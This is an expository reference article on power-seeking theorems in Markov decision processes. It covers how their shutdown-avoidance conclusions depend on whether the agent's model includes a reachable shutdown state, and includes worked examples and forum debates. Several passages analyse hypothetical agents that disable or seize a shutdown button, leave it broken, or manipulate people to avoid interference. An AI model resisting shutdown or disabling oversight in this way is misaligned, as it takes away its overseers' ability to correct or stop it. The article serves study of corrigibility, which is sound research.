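# How formal power-seeking theorems depend on whether the agent's model includes shutdown

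## How the theorems work and where shutdown enters them

Power-seeking theorems describe which actions tend to be best when an agent's goal could be almost anything. They grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, an informal claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same few means useful, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open. Stephen Omohundro proposed a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed another in 2012. Critics replied that this kind of concern attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most later theorems build on the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

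The paper's best-known consequence is that, under certain conditions, most reward functions (rules that score the situations an agent can be in) make it optimal for the agent to avoid shutdown. One of those conditions is that the agent can reach a shutdown state. If an agent's own model of its situation contains no such state, it is unclear what the theorem implies about that agent.

### The decision problem

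The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition rule T(s, a) that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R attaches a number to every state. A policy names an action for every state. If a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value from s₀ is the expected sum

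V(s₀, γ) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Near γ = 0 the next state decides almost everything. As γ approaches 1, only the average reward per step in the long run matters. An optimal policy has the highest value available from every state.

A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can stay forever, because some action leads back to it with certainty. For example, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle. A terminal state is a 1-cycle that the agent cannot leave, because every action leads back to it. A robot whose power has been permanently cut is usually modeled as being in a terminal state.

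Turner and colleagues hold the transition rule fixed, vary the reward function, and ask whether more reward functions favour one action than another.

### Options, copies and a vote

The paper's first figure has eight states. The agent starts at ★ and has three moves. One leads to ∅, a terminal state. Another leads left to an entrance L0, and from there to L1 or L2; the agent can stay in L1 forever, but from L2 it must step back to L1. The remaining move leads right to an entrance R0, and from there to R1 or R2, and on this side the agent can stay in either. No route leads back to ★ or across from one side to the other. (The paper labels these states with small arrows.)

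To compare the two sides without fixing a goal, Turner and colleagues count visits. For each policy, add up the visits it pays to each state, with a visit t steps ahead counting γᵗ. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's visit distribution, f, and F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s. With γ = ½, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there pays L1 two discounted visits. If it alternates, it pays 4/3 to L1 and 2/3 to L2. From ∅ every policy gives the same result, two visits to ∅. A policy's value is just its visit counts multiplied by the rewards and summed, so F(s) lists everything the agent can bring about from s, whatever the rewards turn out to be. This is the paper's sense of "options". L1 has two of them. R1 has three: stay, alternate, or move to R2 and stay there. (The proofs can ignore an option that no reward function makes uniquely best, such as alternating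 forever between R1 and R2.)

The relabelling φ swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, and leaves ★ and ∅ unchanged. It turns both of L1's options into options of R1, so F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1). The relabelling must be an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the original labels.

The central step is to exchange the rewards in the same way. Suppose a reward function R makes L1 the better place to be, so that V\*(L1) > V\*(R1), where V\* is the best attainable value. Let φR be the reward function after the exchange. Whatever the agent could earn from L1 under R it can earn from R1 under φR, because R1's options include the relabelled ones. From L1, meanwhile, it can now earn at most what R1 used to offer. Written as a chain, with the reward function as a subscript:

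V\*\_φR(R1) ≥ V\*\_R(L1) > V\*\_R(R1) ≥ V\*\_φR(L1)

The exchange reverses the ranking. For instance, if L1 and L2 have reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, L1 is worth 1/(1−γ) and R1 is worth 0. After the exchange, L1 is worth 0 and R1 is worth 1/(1−γ). The exchange may not reverse a ranking that starts with R1 ahead, because R1 has an option with no counterpart on the left.

The paper defines a reward function's orbit as the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its values among the states. Each member of the orbit that ranks L1 above R1 has its own counterpart that ranks R1 above L1, so at least as many members rank R1 higher as rank L1 higher. "Most" refers only to this kind of comparison, so X ≥ₘₒₛₜ Y means that in every orbit, at least as many members rank X above Y as rank Y above X, ignoring ties.

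The margin can be narrow when the orbit is small. Suppose one of the eight states is worth 0 and the other seven are worth 1, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. The orbit has eight members, one for each state that could be worth 0. At ★, going right is better than going left in two members (when L0 or L1 is worth 0), going left is better in one (when R0 is worth 0), and the two tie in the other five. If instead one state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, each direction is better in three members.

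Turner and colleagues also define power. The POWER of a state is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the best value attainable from it, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, and the factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, ∅ has POWER ½, the expected value of one draw, and R1 has POWER ⅔, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

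### Proposition 6.9 and its reach

Proposition 6.9 extends the argument from states to actions. Take two actions a and a′ at a state s. Let F(a) be the visit distributions available from s to policies that take a there, and F(a′) the same for a′. Suppose F(a) contains a copy of F(a′). Two conclusions follow, each with its own condition, and each for every γ from 0 to 1:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a tends to lead to states with at least as much power: E[POWER after a] ≥ₘₒₛₜ E[POWER after a′].
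- If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking a, a′ or an action with identical effects, then a tends to be optimal at least as often: P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, a′, γ). Here P is the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function comes from a given distribution. For a single known reward function it is simply 1 or 0.

If a also allows an option that has no counterpart under a′ and is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse inequalities fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

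An action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER ¾ and is optimal with probability ⅓, while going north-east leads to a state with POWER ⅔ and is optimal with probability ⅔. The northern state gives access to everything the other one does and more, but for most reward functions stopping there is a detour.

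In the eight-state figure, the proposition establishes how right compares with left, but not how either compares with shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical study of these arguments, reads the proposition as implying that left tends to beat ∅ at every discount rate. But a move to ∅ produces a visit distribution in which one state fills every step after the first, and no path on the left does this, since the agent must pass through L0. The orbit with a single zero is a counterexample. Shutdown beats left in two cases, when the zero falls on L0 or L1, and loses in only one, when it falls on ∅. Turner and colleagues reach their conclusion about shutdown through a different result, which concerns only where the agent ends up.

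### Corollary 6.14 and the sentence that brings in shutdown

When γ = 1, only long-run average reward counts, and policies that maximise it are "average-optimal". A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which the paper calls its recurrent state distribution (RSD). A policy that settles in L1 for good has the RSD e(L1), which is 1 on L1 and 0 elsewhere. From ★ there are six RSDs: four from settling in L1, R1, R2 or ∅, and two from alternating between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

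Corollary 6.14 concerns any state x in which the agent could settle. Suppose that from s the agent can settle with certainty in x and also in some other state y, so that e(x) and e(y) both belong to RSD(s). Then

P(RSD(s) without e(x), average) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P({e(x)}, average)

For most reward functions, some long-run pattern other than staying in x is average-optimal. If the agent could also settle in a third state, the reverse inequality fails. The proof swaps the rewards of x and y, so wherever staying in x was strictly best, staying in y is now better than staying in x.

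The corollary does not mention shutdown. If the state x is the centre of a room, the corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle there forever. As the authors point out, it does not imply that they avoid crossing the spot. The authors introduce shutdown in one sentence of the discussion that follows, where they write that the agent's task MDP "often represents agent shutdown with terminal states". This premise is an observation about how people build models, and no theorem in the paper supports it.

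Let x be ∅, and suppose the agent could also settle somewhere else. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than ∅. Since ∅ by definition leads nowhere else, a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid entering ∅ at all. The paper adds that deactivating a misbehaving agent might therefore fail, since average-optimal agents would generally prevent it "if physically possible".

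The agent "can reach" shutdown in this sense, with e(∅) in RSD(s), only if some policy ends in shutdown with probability 1. If an operator tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button, whatever the agent does, the corollary doesn't apply to shutdown. Theorem 6.13, a more general result that compares whole sets of RSDs, might cover this case. But it requires one set to contain a copy of the other, and the authors concede that irregular randomness in the environment makes this hard to satisfy.

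Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, include shutdown by definition. In their "shutdown setting", the agent faces a state it never met in training, and one action there leads with probability 1 to a terminal state. The agent receives the terminal state's reward once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it keeps receiving that reward forever. Suppose the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, and the discount rate is high enough for each to count for more than a single visit. Then at least n/(n+1) of the goals consistent with the agent's training, ties aside, favour avoiding shutdown. This result is much stronger than "at least half", but it depends just as much on the model including a terminal state that the agent can reach.

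Summaries tend to omit the premise. The abstract of Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that most reward functions have optimal policies "which avoid deactivation", without saying in which MDPs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful. It limits the result to environments with the right symmetries and calls it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Thorstad repeats the premise but disputes how much should depend on it. This objection is part of the wider dispute over whether the state graph is a free choice.

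### What the authors leave open

Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent fully observes the state. Most real tasks are partially observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The researchers expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they say they have not proved that a hypothetical superintelligent system would seek power.

Optimality was the easiest requirement to relax. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace it with "retargetability". A decision procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if permuting its parameters can change its choice from A to B. Many procedures that are far from optimal are retargetable, though one that returns A whatever its parameters is not. The exchange argument then works much as before, but if the parameters describe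 how much each outcome is worth, shutdown still has to be one of the outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees and utilities over final outcomes instead of MDPs.

Turner himself raised a more basic reservation when he introduced the 2022 paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He wrote that the earlier paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent optimises. The reward function shapes an agent during training, but the trained agent need not pursue it.

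Thorstad objects that an agent whose values favour shutdown maximises those values, not permutations of them. The permuted versions bear on its behaviour only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and he sees no reason to think this of an agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They warn in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and they note in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because the theorems count reward functions and don't explain how training selects one. Krakovna and Kramar fill this gap by assuming that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those compatible with training.

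### The task and the agent's model of it

These MDP results all concern policies that are optimal in some MDP, but they don't specify which one. It could be the task MDP, which correctly describes what the agent's actions do, given how its observations and actions are encoded. It could also be the agent's model, which is the MDP the agent plans with or behaves as if it planned with. If the two are the same, the theorems apply to the agent directly. If they differ, the agent's policy is optimal in its model but may not be optimal in the task MDP, so predicting its behaviour requires checking the theorems' conditions in the model. Checking them in the task MDP shows what a better-informed agent would do.

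An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an example in which the action that seeks power depends on whether power is measured by what the agent knows or by the true dynamics. An agent chooses among an astronomically large number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of the next actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, exactly one action leads to a third terminal state, exactly one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach both left-hand states and the fifth, but over any reasonable timescale it never finds the other two. It therefore knows of two terminal states on the left and only one of the three on the right. With uniform rewards, the expected best outcome on the left is ⅔. On the right it is ½ given what the agent knows, and ¾ given the true dynamics. The agent therefore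 seeks power by going left if power is measured by what it can actually plan for, and by going right if power is measured by the task MDP. The example doesn't involve shutdown, but a shutdown state could be one of the two that the agent never finds.

Shutdown can go missing from a model in more than one way. Imagine a cleaning robot with an off switch on its back.

*Omitted shutdown* means that the model has no state that represents being off. This is usually because of the state encoding, the rule that determines which situations count as the same state. If the robot's states are positions on a floor plan, then being switched on at the door and being switched off at the door are the same state. No reward function over those states can give shutdown its own reward, so there is no shutdown state to exchange and no x to which the corollary could apply.

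*Unreachable shutdown* means that the model has a shutdown state but gives every route to it probability zero. For example, the designers might list "off" among the states, but the robot might estimate its transition probabilities from a month of logs in which nobody touched the switch. The reward for "off" then has no effect on the robot's choices, because e(∅) is not in RSD(s) for any state s in which the robot is running. One recorded shutdown could give the route a positive probability, which could not happen in the floor plan because it has no shutdown state.

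In *disregarded shutdown*, a robot correctly predicts that the caretaker will switch it off at six but chooses its actions as if that would not happen. It uses one model to forecast and another to choose. The theorems apply to the second model, in which the route to ∅ again has probability zero. Further experience does not change the robot's choices, because its forecast was already correct.

In all three cases the corollary no longer implies anything about shutdown, but this doesn't mean that the robot will let the caretaker reach the switch. Proposition 6.9 still applies to whatever the model does contain. If the caretaker has no key to the wing with the most rooms, the robot may well go there under most reward functions, and it will stay on past six for reasons unrelated to the switch.

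## One small decision problem with shutdown drawn five ways

It is easiest to see how much these differences matter in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The one below is new to this reference. An agent begins in a start state with two actions. "Off" leads to the shutdown state ∅. "On" leads to a hub, from which the agent picks one of three states, A, B or C, and stays there forever. Each state's reward is an independent draw from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Only long-run average reward counts, so the rewards of the start state and the hub make no difference. The agent knows its own rewards. The random draw represents the uncertainty of an outsider who wants to predict how often "off" will be optimal.

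When rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that a claim about most reward functions therefore becomes an inequality between probabilities.

### Five versions of the same choice

If the agent's model is correct, "off" is optimal when ∅ has a higher reward than A, B and C. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so this happens in 1/4 of draws, and "on" is strictly better in the other 3/4. Corollary 6.14 guarantees only that "on" is optimal at least half the time. The share is higher here because there are three alternatives to ∅. With n permanent states behind the hub, "on" is better in n/(n+1) of draws, the same fraction that Krakovna and Kramar obtain for trained agents.

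If we delete ∅ from the model, we must also delete the action "off", because a transition rule has to name a next state for every action. The start state then has only one way forward. The share of draws in which "off" is optimal is undefined rather than zero, because the model contains no such action. The theorems still apply to A, B and C, and for each of them the agent settles somewhere else in 2/3 of draws.

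If an agent can actually take the action "off", its model must assign that action some result. If the model has no route to ∅, that result must be wrong, and it can be wrong in different ways.

The model might have "off" lead to the hub as well. ∅ may still be listed as a state, but no action leads to it. The two actions then have identical effects, so both are optimal in every draw. Corollary 6.14 therefore does not apply to ∅, and the reward of ∅ does not affect which action is optimal. An agent that would get 1 from ∅ and 0 from every other state is indifferent between the two actions, and so is an agent with the opposite rewards. Neither has an incentive to seek shutdown or to avoid it.

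Whether this agent shuts down depends on how it breaks ties. If it flips a coin, it will switch itself off half the time while expecting to arrive at the hub. If it takes the first action on its list, it will either always switch itself off or never do so. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar difficulty with agents that are compensated for shutting down. If the compensation keeps an agent exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined. Letting the human break ties would determine the choice. But such an agent is indifferent whenever it could shut down, so it would defer to the human every time, which Carey thinks defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

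An encoding might also wrongly treat ∅ and A as the same state. This is a smaller version of the floor-plan robot example, with A as the position at the door, so it also omits shutdown. In the model, "off" leads straight to A, while "on" leads to the hub and from there to A, B or C. "Off" is optimal only when A has the highest reward, which happens in 1/3 of draws. "On" is optimal in every draw, because the agent can reach all three states through the hub, including A.

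Merging therefore removes every case in which the agent strictly prefers "off" but leaves most of the cases in which it strictly prefers "on" (2/3 of draws instead of 3/4). The agent now prefers "on" because B or C has a higher reward than A, and the reward for being off no longer enters the comparison. In the remaining third of draws, the two options tie only if there is no discounting. With any discounting, "off" becomes strictly better if A's reward is also higher than the hub's, because "off" reaches A one step sooner.

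An encoding can also split shutdown into too many states. Formally, an agent in ∅ goes on taking actions. Suppose the state includes a log of the first key the agent presses after shutdown, and there are three keys. ∅ then becomes three permanent states, and the agent chooses among them. Each action can now lead to three permanent states, so "off" is optimal in 1/2 of draws. With nine keys, it is optimal in 9/12, or 3/4, which reverses the original odds. Corollary 6.14 still holds for each copy of ∅, since any given copy is best in only 1/12 of draws. Theorem 6.13, which compares sets of outcomes, now favours "off", because the nine copies contain a relabelled version of A, B and C.

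The result depends on two assumptions about the log. First, reward functions must be able to give the copies different rewards. If all nine always get the same reward, they count as one state and the share returns to 1/4. Second, the agent must control which key the log records. If the key is random, the expected reward of "off" is the average of the copies' rewards, which is seldom very high. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of k copies exceeds the best of A, B and C is 1/8 + 1/(8k). This is 1/4 for one copy, 1/6 for three and about 0.14 for nine, so adding copies makes shutdown less likely to be the best choice. Thorstad uses a split of ∅ to argue against the theorems, and Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* defends them against a similar argument.

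These are the shares of draws in each version:

| Shutdown in the model | "Off" strictly better | Tie | "On" strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Omitted, with no "off" action | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Unreachable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged with A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Split into three | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Split into nine | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

### A button the agent can disable

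In most discussions of shutdown, someone else controls the switch and the agent chooses whether to interfere. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it works. After each step, its operators press a shutdown button with probability p, and from then on it gets no reward. Instead of working, the agent can spend one step disabling the button. It gets no reward for that step, but the operators cannot shut it down during it. Let the discount rate γ be 0.99 and p be 0.01.

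If the agent leaves the button alone, it earns 1 now, and with probability 1 − p it is in the same position one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−p)V, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1−p)) = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.25

If the agent disables the button, it earns nothing now and 1 at every later step, which is worth γ/(1−γ) = 99. We can ignore the option of disabling the button later, because an agent that survives a step faces the same choice again, so if waiting is better now, it will always be better. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses the same model and gets the same two numbers.

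Suppose the agent believes that p = 0, while the operators still press the button with probability 0.01. In the agent's model, leaving the button alone is worth 1/(1−γ) = 100 and disabling it is worth 99, so the agent leaves it alone to avoid losing one step's reward. Leaving it alone is actually worth only 50.25, so an agent with the correct model would disable the button. An agent that disregards shutdown also leaves the button alone, whatever probability of shutdown it predicts.

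How small must the believed probability be for this to work? Disabling is better when

γ/(1−γ) > 1/(1 − γ + γp)

Both denominators are positive, so multiplying out gives γ(1−γ) + γ²p > 1 − γ. Moving the first term to the right leaves γ²p > (1−γ)², and therefore

p > ((1−γ)/γ)²

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1/9801, or about 0.0001. Saklakov solves the same inequality for the discount rate and finds that disabling the button is worthwhile when γ exceeds (1−√p)/(1−p), which is about 0.91 when p = 0.01.

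The threshold is low because it is the square of a small number. At γ = 0.99 the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead. It risks a press at each step, and a press would make it lose up to about 100 units of reward. The expected loss is therefore around 10,000 times p, while disabling the button means giving up only 1 unit. The threshold rises to about 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and falls to about one in a million at γ = 0.999. An agent with γ of ½ or less never disables the button, whatever the risk.

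The incentive to disable the button thus disappears only if the agent believes the probability of shutdown is zero or very close to it, so the method of estimation matters. Suppose two agents learn p from the same log, in which nobody has ever pressed the button. The first uses the observed frequency, so its estimate is 0 after a single step. The second uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary press and one imaginary quiet step, so its estimate after n quiet steps is 1/(n+2). If the second agent planned with this estimate as if it were exact, it would keep disabling the button until it had seen 9,800 quiet steps.

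Doubt about the model has a similar effect. Suppose the agent assigns probability w to p being 0.01 and the rest to p being 0, and must choose once and for all. Leaving the button alone is then worth about 100 − 49.75w, so disabling it is better once w exceeds 2 per cent. The threshold is this low because disabling a button that nobody would press loses only 1 unit, while failing to disable one that the operators do use loses 48.75.

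This arithmetic doesn't rely on the power-seeking theorems, because it fixes the rewards at 1 for working and 0 for being off. Saklakov presents the model partly as an application of Turner and colleagues' results, and concludes that for almost all reward functions the agent will avoid or prevent shutdown. That claim is too strong, because "most" means exactly half in this model. If p is positive, the agent can end up only off for good or running for good without a button. When the rewards of those two states are independent draws and only the long-run average counts, each state is better in half the draws. The gap between 50.25 and 99 comes from assuming that working is rewarded and being off isn't. That assumption may well be reasonable for an agent built to work, but it needs a separate argument.

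### Blocking the button on purpose and by accident

An agent that plans with p = 0 has no reason to stop its operators from pressing the button. It may stop them anyway.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a model by Elliott Thornley that helps separate the cases. The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case a press follows with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to press the button itself, which raises it to h. From several assumptions about the agent's preferences, Thornley proves that the agent will reliably choose prevention if it prefers some of the prospects it expects without a press to some of those it expects after one. The agent chooses prevention because f is lower than g, so it loses this reason if its own model sets all three probabilities to zero.

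This suggests a way to test whether an agent is resisting shutdown on purpose: set p, the probability of a press, to zero in the agent's model, keep everything else the same, and see whether it still blocks the button. If it no longer does, it was resisting on purpose. If it still does, the action's other effects are enough to explain the choice, and blocking the button may be an accident. The agent that chose 99 over 50.25 was resisting on purpose, because with p = 0 it would leave the button alone.

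An agent could disable the button accidentally. Suppose the button contains a part that would make the agent 2 per cent more productive from the next step on, but taking the part disables the button. For the agent that believes p = 0, taking the part is worth 99 × 1.02 = 100.98 and leaving the button intact is worth 100, so it takes the part. It would do the same for any improvement above 1/99, or about 1 per cent.

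Carey gives a similar example. The agent receives the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by carrying on from the point where the human can give the order. If bypassing that point would slightly reduce its reward, the agent doesn't do so, and the human can shut it down. But the agent will bypass it for even a trivial gain, and no instructions from the human can then make the game worth playing. Carey suggests that the gain could come from the button itself, whose physical or computational resources might be useful for something else. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports the same sensitivity in a simulated agent that produces cars. A correction term in the agent's reward makes it indifferent to whether someone presses the button, but doesn't cancel side effects on production. The agent therefore prefers to press or disable the button when doing so slightly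 raises output, and leaves it alone when doing so slightly reduces output.

An observer who sees only a disabled button could not tell the two kinds of agent apart, but they differ in how much reward they would give up to disable it. The agent that believes p = 0 gains 0.98 by taking the useful part, so losing one more step's reward is enough to deter it. The agent that knows p = 0.01 would give up as much as 48.75 to disable the button, even if the button contained nothing useful. Saklakov calculates this figure as the largest loss at which confronting the operators is rational. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* recommends building the agent and the button so that interference takes substantial physical resources, and says this is typically not very difficult. That seems a sound remedy for an agent that disables the button by accident. To deter one that resists on purpose, the obstacle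 would have to take away about fifty times as much reward, and more if the agent were more patient.

The agent's other options can also make it impossible to switch off without any contact with the button, for example by leading into the wing for which the caretaker has no key. In the version of the problem without ∅, suppose B and C are inside that wing and A is outside it. In 2/3 of draws, the agent then ends up where nobody can switch it off.

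*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a case that is harder to classify. Its agent has no direct incentive to prevent people from using the stop button, but its goals may give it an indirect one. If the agent could produce more by threatening people, and taking control of the button were a feasible first step, its best plan could include seizing the button. The agent would do this deliberately, but in order to threaten people rather than to stay on.

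Leaving shutdown out of the model also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it would take one step that earns no reward. With p = 0 in the model, repairing the button is worth 99 and ignoring it is worth 100, so the agent leaves it broken for the same reason it didn't disable a working one. Similarly, the agent has no reason to give a successor a shutdown button, which would take some effort to include and, in the agent's model, achieve nothing. Carey lists four requirements for an agent that accepts correction: it should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to press the button itself, and build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Planning with p = 0 helps with the second and third requirements, as long as side effects don't interfere, but not with the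 first or fourth.

A designer could reward the agent for preserving its overseer, but the reward may have to be large. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) considers an agent, the "child", that earns one reward from its own pursuits and another for serving the requests of a "mother" who can interrupt it. Switching her off takes the child one step, after which it can follow its own pursuits without interruption, as in the button example. With the paper's settings, the child keeps her on only if the reward for serving her is at least about 82 per cent of the reward from its own pursuits. If the reward for serving her is fixed, the child will therefore switch her off once its own pursuits are rewarding enough.

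*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that an agent can also have a reason of its own to keep the switch if it is uncertain what its human wants. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth ½. The paper proves that the robot has a positive incentive to keep the switch whenever the human is rational and the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. But waiting is better than acting at once only because the human sometimes uses the switch. If the robot's model gives those cases probability zero, waiting is worth no more than acting at once, and the robot has no incentive to keep the switch.

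## Is the state graph a free choice? Pac-Man, a chatbot and a shutdown with many states

Splitting shutdown into several states can make it likely instead of unlikely, so an analyst who is free to split it or not can make the power-seeking theorems support almost any conclusion about shutdown. A commenter named ofer on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to an early version of Turner's results, and the two argued about it at length.

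### An unread blog

The objection starts with a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog's contents in the state, two routes to the library lead to different states because they leave different entries. Different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the graph is a tree. If the student has the same number of actions in every state, the tree branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER.

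This happens because POWER averages over rewards drawn separately for each state. Neighbouring states in the tree have the same structure ahead of them, and the rewards come from the same distribution, so the best attainable value is the same on average. In a finite tree this is exact only for states at the same depth, since a state near the end has fewer outcomes ahead of it. But the agent only ever chooses between states at the same depth, so the objection still works. No action counts as seeking power any more, even though the blog affects nothing else in the student's life. ofer thought that avoiding this would require choosing the distribution over reward functions carefully.

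Turner wrote that he used to accept a simpler version of the worry but had come to think it was wrong. In this version, a dead end in a graph might be a million states that look alike to us, in which case most reward functions would favour the dead end.

### Pac-Man and the encodings

Turner's reply begins with what engineers must decide to train an agent. A policy takes in an observation and returns an action, so they have to choose the observations (camera images, say, or the screens of a video game) and the actions (perhaps the numbers 1 to 10, which go to a motor or to the game program). The world then determines what the agent observes next. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, then the observations are the states and the real dynamics are the transition rule, so the analyst has nothing left to choose.

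His example is Pac-Man, a game in which the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it. He keeps the game's dynamics but ignores its usual score, and supposes that a lost game ends in a terminal state showing the final position. If Pac-Man goes left, the red ghost catches him, and if he goes right, the game continues. With a discount rate near 1, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, because an agent that dies now is stuck with one final screen, while an agent that plays on can still reach many others.

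Turner says that describing the red-ghost ending as "5 googolplex" terminal states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) makes a factual claim about the encoding, and that the claim is false. The claim also implies that a reward function could give each of those states its own reward. Turner agrees that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

The answer works well against someone who only redescribes the game. A programmer could still change the number of endings, for instance by showing the same blank screen after every loss, but that would change what the agent observes.

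Turner's argument fixes the task MDP but leaves the agent's own model open, so it settles less about shutdown than it might seem to. He explains in the comments that by "model" he means the MDP that the encodings and the dynamics define, not the agent's picture of the world. He later listed among the limits of his results that they do not deal with an agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

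Pac-Man's death is also not the agent's shutdown. The agent is a program, and it keeps receiving the final screen after the ghost catches the character. Turner mentions in passing that the computer running the game might suffer a hardware failure or be hit by a gamma ray, but he doesn't think such events are worth modelling over the timescales of training. That is a sensible choice for Pac-Man, but the encodings and dynamics don't determine it. No game screen represents a computer without power, so an encoding made of game screens omits shutdown. The condition for treating observations as states concerns what the agent sees next, and an agent whose computer is off sees nothing, so the analyst has to ignore the event or add a state for it.

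### Who chooses the interface?

A commenter called Adam accepted most of the reply. He agreed that the MDP is more or less fixed once engineers have chosen the interface between agent and world, but argued that the choice of interface is itself subjective. He imagined a Pac-Man game with three states: the start, the red ghost, and "live happily ever after", which replaces everything on the right. With one terminal state on each side, neither direction has an advantage, and going right no longer counts as seeking power.

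Adam didn't think anybody should build such an agent. Modellers want few states to keep the model simple and many to make the agent perform well. An agent with his three states could not play the game, because after going right it would see the same thing whatever the ghosts did. He thought his own example had too few states to perform well and ofer's was too complex. There may be no single correct encoding, but he expected the reasonable ones to be similar enough to lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

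Turner replied that the choice of architecture is an empirical question. To predict what an agent will do, one needs the real dynamics, beliefs about which architecture its builders will use, and beliefs about the reward function given that architecture. One may be unsure about all of these, but only in the ordinary way. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, though he was not yet claiming it. Adam also worried that one might have to run optimal agents to find the right encoding, which would be a dangerous way to check for power-seeking. Turner answered that one can check using the encodings and the dynamics, without running any agents.

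The two positions seem compatible. An analyst cannot choose the state graph of an existing agent, but the agent's designers did choose it, at least in part. The claim that Turner stopped short of making matters most for shutdown, and it looks doubtful. One extra sensor, which registers whether the power is on, could make the corollary about shutdown apply to the floor-plan robot.

Another commenter suspected that reward often reaches an agent through a channel separate from its sensors. If so, reward might depend on facts missing from the agent's observations, and the encodings would not describe the whole problem. Turner asked for a concrete example but did not get one he could follow. Shutdown could be one, since a designer might want to penalise a robot for hours spent switched off, which its states cannot record.

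### A chatbot whose customer has left

In the longest exchange, ofer conceded that if an agent can lose its ability to influence the world, its state graph is not a regular tree, however complex the world is, and POWER can generally be expected to be higher in states where the agent keeps that ability. But whether the agent can lose this ability in the model may depend on how the state is encoded. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot by reinforcement learning, where each episode is one conversation with a customer and the state is all the text that both have written. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the chatbot can always extend the record in new ways, and POWER is the same in every state.

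Suppose a chatbot sends two messages, each either "a" or "b", and only the final record has a reward, drawn independently for each record. There are four possible final records, so each opening message is best in half of the draws. Now suppose that an opening "b" makes the customer leave and closes the record. The possible final records are then "b", "aa" and "ab", so opening with "a" is best in 2/3 of draws. This preference for keeping the customer in the conversation arises only because the record closes when the customer leaves.

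Turner agreed that POWER is constant when the record never closes, and he saw no problem with that, because no behavior in this setting is useful for most reward functions. In reply, ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner thought this changed the example. No policy is more capable than an optimal one, and optimal policies in the pure text MDP don't tend to do these things. If the chatbot's messages can affect whether people shut it off or interfere with it, its environment contains more than text. The graph is then no longer regular, and POWER can differ from state to state.

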